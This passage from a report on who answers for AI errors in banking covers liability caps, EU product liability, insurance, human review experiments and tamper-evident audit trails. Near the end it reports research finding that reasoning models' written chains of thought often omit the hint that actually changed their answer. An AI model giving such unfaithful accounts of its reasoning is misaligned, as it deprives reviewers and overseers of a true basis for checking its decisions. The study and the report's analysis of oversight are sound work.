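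Finastra's *Glia Terms and Conditions* (2023), which covered the resale of Glia's platform by another company, disclaimed any warranty about results and capped Glia's liability at twelve months' fees. These terms predate the guarantee, and the current contract may differ. If a similar cap applied, a bank that paid 200,000 a year in fees and owed customers 500,000 for a misquoted rate would still bear 300,000.

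The bank also remains responsible to its customers despite Glia's promise. A customer who relied on the wrong rate would complain to the bank, as Moffatt did to the airline, and the bank could only seek its money back from Glia afterwards. The guarantee is still worth having because the bank can enforce it, and Glia is probably right that a buyer can learn something from a supplier's refusal to put a promise in writing.

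### Product liability in Europe

The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive gives people injured by software a claim against its maker that no contract can exclude. The directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product, and applies to products that come onto the market after 9 December 2026. Liability is strict, so the claimant doesn't have to prove carelessness. Courts can order the maker to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult.

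These rules don't cover the loss of the applicant in case B, though they would otherwise be ideal for her. The directive compensates people for death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data that they don't use for professional purposes. She could therefore claim if a faulty banking app deleted her family photos. The directive's recitals state that pure economic loss, invasion of privacy and discrimination don't trigger liability by themselves. Pure economic loss is financial loss that doesn't follow from an injury or damaged property, such as the extra €300 in interest that she pays another lender after a faulty credit tool leads to her being refused a loan.

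The bank in case A has no claim either, because the directive protects only natural persons.

The usual argument for this limit is that financial losses can spread indefinitely. One wrong profit figure could mislead thousands of investors, each with a different loss, and a small software company could owe more than it will ever earn. This is a good reason for caution about investment research, but a much weaker one for consumer credit, where the tool assesses one identifiable person and the loss is usually modest.

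Claimants with purely financial losses have to rely on data protection law or national liability law, which varies by country. German law generally doesn't compensate such losses when simple carelessness causes them outside a contract, while French law compensates them more readily.

The European Commission's AI Liability Directive, proposed in 2022, would have made such claims easier. Courts could have ordered disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presumed that a defendant's fault had caused the AI's output. National law would still have determined which kinds of loss to compensate. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement, so a refused applicant who blames a supplier still has to prove how the supplier's tool went wrong.

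### Insurance

Most business insurance was written without AI in mind, so lawyers have to work out whether an ordinary policy covers losses caused by an AI tool. For financial firms and their suppliers, the main policy is professional liability insurance, which covers claims by customers who lost money through the firm's mistakes. It might cover a claim by a client close to retirement whose adviser used a tool that recommended too many shares. Directors' and officers' insurance can cover managers whom shareholders sue over a badly supervised tool. The FCA forbids British firms to insure against its fines.

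Case A mostly falls outside these policies, because liability insurance covers what the bank owes to others and here the bank lost its own money. Insurance against a borrower's default might pay if the bank had bought it in advance, whether or not AI contributed to the lending decision.

In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. These policies cover bodily injury, property damage and wrongs such as defamation. A bank that gives a customer a false interest rate causes none of these, so the exclusions affect finance less than headlines suggested.

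A broader exclusion, drafted by the insurer W. R. Berkley for professional and directors' policies, would matter more because it would remove cover for claims arising from almost any use of AI. An insurer might then refuse a claim over bad advice because an employee had used a chatbot to draft part of it. An adviser should check for such an exclusion when renewing a policy, since a firm that uses language models in most of its work could be paying for cover that hardly ever applies.

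Some insurers sell cover specifically for AI failures. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018, and in 2025 the Canadian company Armilla and underwriters at Lloyd's of London launched a policy that covers losses when an AI tool underperforms. Such policies usually pay only if the tool falls short of a measured standard. For example, an insurer might test a tool, find that it uses an outdated filing in 4% of memos, and agree to pay if the rate rises above 6%. If the rate is still 4% when the bank in case A makes its bad loan, the bank gets nothing, because the tool is performing no worse than it did in the test.

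The testing that comes with insurance may be more valuable than the payout. With a 2% yearly chance of a 30m loss, an insurer that adds 40% for costs and profit would charge 0.02 × 30m × 1.4 = 0.84m a year, nearly as much as the tool itself. If better controls cut the chance to 0.5%, the premium would fall to 0.21m. The bank would then save 0.63m a year for being careful, a more immediate reward than a smaller chance of a loss it may never have expected. This works only if the insurer can measure the risk, and its data may soon be out of date because the tools change several times a year.

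A supplier's insurance matters most to customers when the supplier is bankrupt. It can pay a claim that would otherwise be worthless, if the policy covers AI and its limit is high enough.

### Oversight of critical suppliers

Britain and the EU have also begun to supervise some technology suppliers directly. The British Treasury can designate a supplier as a critical third party if its failure could threaten the stability of the financial system. Financial regulators can then demand information, order tests of its resilience and, as a last resort, restrict its services to financial firms. The rules took effect in January 2025, but a year later the Treasury hadn't designated any supplier.

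The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has applied since January 2025. In November 2025 the European supervisors named 19 critical suppliers under the Act, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. The supervisors can inspect these suppliers, make recommendations and impose daily penalties for refusing to cooperate. The Act also requires a financial firm's contracts for critical or important functions to include rights of access and audit. These rights give a European bank a better starting point than a developer's standard terms would.

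Both regimes deal mainly with outages, cyberattacks and many firms' dependence on a few suppliers. A model that is always available but uses the wrong filing 4% of the time would cause little concern under either. Supervisors could take an interest if a faulty update affected hundreds of banks at once, but their aim would be to protect the financial system.

Neither regime gives an injured customer compensation from the supplier or a place to complain about it. The applicant in case B can't ask the supervisors to correct her record or to make the supplier explain its tool. She might benefit if an inspection led the supplier to match people by date of birth as well as name, but only the next time she applied for a loan.

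## Human review and decision records as safeguards

Contracts and insurance determine who pays for a mistake, but most firms rely on human review to prevent one. A person checks or approves the tool's output before it takes effect. Firms also need an audit trail, a tamper-evident record of inputs, model versions, outputs and approvals, so that somebody can later reconstruct a decision and find out what went wrong. Human review has done poorly in experiments. Audit trails look more promising, though nobody appears to have tested the main proposals for language models in a working bank.

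### An experiment with bankers and recruiters

The best evidence on lending comes from a study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. In the summer of 2023, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues asked 1,411 banking and human resources professionals in Italy and Germany to choose whom to lend to or hire. The professionals received advice from conventional statistical models, not language models.

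The applicants were real people from an earlier stage of the study. In that stage, 528 members of the public each received a loan of about €4.30, which tripled in value, and decided how much to give back. They also spent five minutes adding up numbers. The researchers then trained models to predict who would repay or perform well. The "generic" models used gender and nationality, and favoured men strongly and Germans somewhat, while the "fair" models ignored both characteristics.

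Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants. About a third decided alone, a third had advice from a fair model and a third from a generic one. Bankers received whatever one of their chosen applicants had repaid, so they had a reason to choose well. The researchers warned people with the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, and the screen showed how it had graded each applicant's gender and nationality.

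Despite the warning, people followed the generic model as readily as others followed the fair one. Professionals who decided alone somewhat favoured women. Those who used the fair model showed no such preference, and those who used the generic model favoured men. The generic model also led people to discriminate against Italians, while the fair model did not reduce bias by nationality.

Even when a model clearly favored one applicant, these reviewers chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned more by always following the advice. They ignored much of what was useful in the advice but still absorbed some of its bias. A bank that judged its reviewers by how often they overrule the tool would have rated them as highly independent despite that bias.

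The EU Policy Lab (2025), summarising the study for policymakers, concluded that human oversight alone can't prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it. The experiment supports the first claim better than the second, because people's own preferences influenced decisions no more with a model than without one. Participants also had very little at stake, whereas a real underwriter has a whole file to read and could lose their job.

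### Following a language model's advice

HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* describes a similar experiment on hiring, in which University of Washington researchers simulated language-model advice. Participants picked three of five candidates to interview in each of four rounds. Four of the candidates were equally qualified, and details such as names and student societies signalled their race. Participants received no advice in the first round. In the others, the advice was neutral, moderately biased or severely biased, with rates of bias based on the team's earlier study of three real systems.

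The 528 participants chose candidates of different races about equally when they had no advice or neutral advice. When the simulated model favoured one group, they also favoured that group in up to 90% of cases. Taking a test of unconscious associations beforehand reduced the bias by 13%.

The reviewers probably followed the advice so closely because they had little else to base a decision on. The qualified candidates were equally good, so reviewers could follow a recommendation without ignoring any visible fact. Borderline loan applications are similar, and they are the ones banks most often send to a person.

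Neither experiment tested factual errors like the one in case A, where the tool took an interest expense from an old filing. Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2023) came closer in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*. They designed a business problem, with a spreadsheet and interview notes, that GPT-4 would tend to get wrong, and gave it to management consultants. About 84% of the consultants who worked without AI reached the right answer, compared with 60% to 70% of those who used it. GPT-4 is long out of date, but people may not have become any better at noticing a persuasive mistake, since better models, if anything, give them less practice.

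### How a reviewer becomes the person to blame

*LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) reviews 122 studies of accountability for language models. It distinguishes ceremonial review, a formal sign-off, from substantive review, in which the reviewer questions the evidence and reasoning. It also finds that writers who call for human oversight often don't specify who should review what, with what information, or with what authority to overrule the tool.

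Suppose a bank gives an analyst 60 loan memos to approve in an eight-hour day, or 8 minutes for each. Comparing a memo's figures with the latest accounts takes 20 minutes, so the analyst can properly check at most 24 memos and has to sign the other 36 on trust. One of those 36 is the memo in case A. When the company defaults, the bank finds the analyst's signature under a statement that the figures are correct.

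The manager who set the quota made this outcome likely, but that manager's name isn't on the memo. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in the analyst's position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers, and the analyst similarly absorbs the blame, protecting the bank's managers and the tool's supplier.

A lack of authority can weaken review as much as a lack of time. If the analyst can accept a figure with one click but needs two managers' consent to reject it, accepting will nearly always be easier. An analyst who can report an outdated filing but can't have it removed will see the same figure again.

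Gaudeul and colleagues held follow-up interviews with 13 of the professionals and found them unwilling to challenge their employer's guidelines. The professionals wanted clearer instructions on when to overrule a tool. They also complained that they got no feedback on how decisions had turned out, and without it a reviewer can't learn which recommendations to distrust.

A bank that wants real review has to give reviewers enough time, access to the source documents and the right to stop a decision without penalty. It should also record who set their workload. In Britain, a quota that made checking impossible would weaken a senior manager's claim to have taken reasonable steps.

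### Reviewing decisions or the whole process

In May 2026, Risk.net's *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* reported that Bank of England and FSB executives considered the usual human review of individual generative AI outputs inadequate. They wanted firms to assign responsibility for the integrity of the entire process, as firms did before generative AI.

In case A, someone would then be accountable for the document store, the search and the memo together. This makes sense because replacing one old filing corrects every future memo about that company, whereas a reviewer has to catch the error in each memo.

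Many firms have similar doubts. The Bank of England (2026) held roundtables with banks and insurers in late 2025, where several participants wanted to put more emphasis on testing, monitoring and limits on what AI systems can do. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) for June record a discussion among industry members and other experts, who observed that firms rely widely on human review even though it isn't practical everywhere. Members suggested more wargaming, in which a firm simulates bad outcomes and unexpected inputs. (Firms also save money if they need fewer reviewers, so their agreement isn't disinterested.)

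Another option is for one AI system to check another. The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* reports that the limits of human review at scale shaped the FSB's June draft. If a tool makes an error in 4% of memos and an independent checker misses a tenth of those errors, only 0.4% of memos go out wrong. But the checker must not share the tool's sources of error. In case A, a second model that searched the same document store could find the same old filing and confirm the wrong figure.

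The case for reviewing individual decisions is strongest when the harm falls on one person. In case B, the bank refused an applicant because its tool had retrieved another person's default. Even if 99% of refusals are correct, ten of every thousand are mistakes, and the high average accuracy doesn't help those applicants. A human reviewer may also notice an error that no designer thought to test for. If the applicant is 21 and the record shows a mortgage default from when she was 16, almost anyone who reads both facts will realise that something is wrong.

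The FSB's final report keeps a place for such review. According to The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026), which carried a Reuters report, the FSB wants firms to lay down clearly which situations are risky enough that an AI agent has to get a person's approval. Triggers of this kind also make sense for ordinary lending tools. Suppose a lender has 1,000 files a month, 30 of them with an error, and 50 hours of reviewers' time. (All these numbers are invented.)

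| Files reviewed | Minutes per file | Errors in those files | Share caught | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 3 | 30 | 30% | 9 |
| The 200 in which a single credit record decides the outcome | 15 | 24 | 80% | About 19 |

The trigger doubles the number of errors caught without extra reviewing effort, but only if the lender has guessed correctly where the errors are. If the 200 files contained fewer than 12 of the 30 errors, a quick look at every file would have caught more. The lender can check for this by having someone carefully review a random sample of the other 800. Somebody also has to choose the trigger and answer for that choice, so the officials' demand for responsibility over the whole process still applies.

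### What an audit trail contains

After a complaint, a bank often can't say which version of a tool was running or who approved it, because the information is scattered across software logs, settings files and emails. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes putting it all in one chronological log.

Software writes most of the log entries, for instance when an engineer changes the prompt or the tool answers a question. People write the rest, for instance when a manager approves a new version, waives a normal control for a limited time, or attests that a dataset is properly licensed. Each entry written by a person records who made the decision, why, what it covers, any conditions and the supporting evidence. A bank could also require an approval in the log before any version goes live.

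To make tampering detectable, the software gives every entry a fingerprint, or hash, calculated from its contents and the previous entry's hash:

hashₙ = SHA-256(entryₙ, hashₙ₋₁)

SHA-256 is a standard formula that turns any text into a 256-bit number, called a hash. Changing one character of the text produces a different hash. If a manager backdates an approval after a complaint, the entry no longer matches its hash. If the manager replaces that hash too, it no longer matches the copy stored in the next entry.

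Someone who controls the entire log could still change an entry and recalculate every later hash, or delete the last few entries, and leave a chain that looks intact. The bank can guard against this by depositing the latest hash with an outside party every day. Ojewale and colleagues suggest external timestamps, which would serve this purpose, and digital signatures, which help establish who wrote each entry. They have built a small open-source version of the log, but they leave to future research how auditors would use it and whether it would change anyone's behaviour.

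Chaturvedi and colleagues address the related question of who should keep which records. Their architecture has four layers, ordered by distance from the model, and someone is accountable for each. The last column shows how the architecture applies to case B.

| Layer | Who answers | What to record in case B |
|---|---|---|
| The model and its origins | The model developer | The exact version, and how the developer tested it |
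| The application | The tool's builder and the bank | The search settings, the retrieved record and the answer |
| Human review | The bank and the loan officer | Who reviewed the file, what they saw and what they decided |
| Governance and redress | The bank | Approvals, complaints and corrections |

Ojewale and colleagues think accountability most often breaks down between the model and the application, because a bank has no authority over the developer. They propose that the developer publish signed references to its own log, so that a bank could confirm the model's version without seeing trade secrets. In its June draft, the FSB recommended that banks use contracts to secure timely information when a supplier controls the settings. Both proposals depend on the supplier's cooperation.

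Chaturvedi and colleagues synthesized the architecture from other research and don't claim to have validated it. It also assumes that a person reviews each output before anyone acts on it. But an AI agent may complete a payment before anyone reviews it, so a bank would have to limit in advance what the agent can do and be able to reverse its actions.

### A sample record for case B

An audit trail for case B might include these invented entries. Each would also carry its hash.

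| Entry | Written by | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Deployment software, 2 June, 08:55 | Search version 14 replaces version 13. Version 13 matched name and date of birth. Version 14 matches name only. |
| 2 | J. Morris, head of loan operations, 2 June, 09:10 | Approves version 14. Reason: version 13 found no credit record for 6% of applicants. Evidence: a test on 200 files that counted records found. |
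| 3 | Loan tool, 9 July, 10:14:05 | Application 5521. Applicant born 14 September 2004. |
| 4 | Search software, 9 July, 10:14:06 | Version 14 retrieves credit record C-8830. Person born 2 November 1971. Mortgage default in May 2021. |
| 5 | Loan tool, 9 July, 10:14:09 | Model version 3.2, prompt version 8. Output: "Mortgage default in 2021. Recommend refusal." |
| 6 | L. Brandt, loan officer, 9 July, 16:31 | Accepts the recommendation after 40 seconds, without opening C-8830. Brandt's 85th file of the day. |

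When the applicant complains, an investigator can work through the record as follows.

1. Recalculate the hashes. They match, so there is no sign that anyone has altered the entries.
2. Compare entries 3 and 4. The dates of birth differ, so the tool used another person's record.
3. Check record C-8830 with the credit bureau. The default really does belong to the person born in 1971, so the bureau hadn't merged two people's files.
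4. Compare entries 4 and 5. The model repeated the default correctly, so it did not hallucinate.
5. Look at entries 1 and 2. The search stopped using dates of birth on 2 June. Morris approved the change after a test that counted how many records the search found, not whether they belonged to the right people.
6. Look at entry 6. Brandt could have noticed the mismatch but spent only 40 seconds on the file, near the end of a very long queue.
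7. Search for other refusals since 2 June in which the two dates of birth differ. Suppose there are 31. The bank can contact all 31 people, including those who never suspected an error.

The record lets the bank restore the date-of-birth check and ask who gave Brandt 85 files, when it might otherwise have only apologised to one applicant and reprimanded Brandt. The search for other victims may be the most valuable step, because people in case B rarely know they have anything to complain about.

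Entry 2 also has a flaw, because the software put version 14 into use 15 minutes before Morris approved it. A rule that blocks unapproved versions would have prevented that, but it wouldn't have improved the test.

### The same prompt can give a different answer

An investigator who reruns a decision might not get the original answer. When Lee and colleagues had models reread identical company documents, the investment view changed for about 6% to 7% of the documents. Some of this variation is by design, since models normally choose each word partly at random. Setting the "temperature" to zero makes a model always choose the word it rates most probable, which ought to remove the variation.

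Language models often give different answers to the same prompt, even at temperature zero. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (He, 2025) reports that an open model from Alibaba gave 80 different answers to one prompt sent 1,000 times at that setting. The main cause is rounding, which can make a sum depend on the order of the additions. On a typical computer, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A busy server processes requests in groups, and the size of the group can change the order of the additions inside the model. The differences are tiny, but occasionally one changes a word, and every later word can then change too.

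With modified software, all 1,000 answers were identical. A bank that runs its own model could therefore make decisions repeatable, though the model would run somewhat more slowly. A bank that rents a model depends on the developer to make this change. Both banks should store the original answer. A different answer on a rerun doesn't prove that someone falsified the log.

### Suppliers change the model

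Reruns are even less informative when the model has changed. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) reports that GPT-4's accuracy on the same questions about prime numbers fell from 84% in March 2023 to 51% in June. Both versions were called GPT-4, so a log that records only that name would not show which one was used.

Members of the Bank of England's consortium pointed out that firms and suppliers can update the parts of an AI system independently. If the model, the prompt, the search settings and the document store each had three versions in a year, there would be 3⁴ = 81 possible combinations. A bank therefore has to record the version of each part for every decision. Even with a perfect record, it can't rerun the decision if the developer has withdrawn the model.

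### A model's stated reason may not be the real one

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The FSB's draft lists logging this reasoning as a way to help explain outputs. According to the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) for February, one member thought that tracking a model's reasoning could be helpful.

Recording a model's written reasoning can help reviewers, but the reasoning may leave out what decided the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic researchers gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one answer. When the hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1's reasoning 39% of the time, and the remaining explanations gave other reasons.

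An applicant's name could affect a model's lending recommendation even when the model's written reasoning discusses only her debts. A lender that copied that reasoning into a refusal letter could unknowingly breach its duty to give accurate reasons. An investigator should treat the reasoning as a lead to follow up. Rerunning the file with one fact changed is a better test of what influenced the result.

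### What a record can prove

Ojewale and colleagues caution that an audit trail establishes the order of events but not their causes. In case B, the record proves that the tool retrieved the wrong default three seconds before it recommended refusal, but not that the bank would otherwise have made the loan, because the applicant's debts might also have been too high. The bank would have to assess the corrected file to find out.

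The hashes prove only that nobody has changed an entry since the software wrote it, assuming the latest hash is safe with an outside party. They don't prove that the entry was true when it was written. Morris could have written "tested for accuracy" in entry 2 without running any test, though a missing link to the results would look suspicious. Brandt's 40 seconds are good evidence of a hasty review, but a review that took 20 minutes could also have been careless.

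Privacy limits what a bank should record. Ojewale and colleagues recommend logging as little personal information as possible and using hashes or redacted summaries in place of full text. A hash can confirm that a stored document hasn't changed, but nobody can read the document from it. If the bank had redacted the dates of birth in entries 3 and 4, the investigator could not have found the error from the log. The bank has to keep such details where an investigator can reach them, restrict who may look, and record everyone who does.

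A detailed log can also help a customer to sue, which gives a bank some reason to record less or delete the log early. Storage costs are a poor reason to do either, since at 50 kilobytes per decision, five years of records at 100,000 decisions a year would take up 25 gigabytes and fit on a cheap memory stick. The EU's AI Act will require deployers of high-risk systems to keep logs for at least six months, but the borrower in case A might not default until two years after the loan. By then, a bank that kept its logs only for the minimum period would have deleted the evidence of which filing the tool used.
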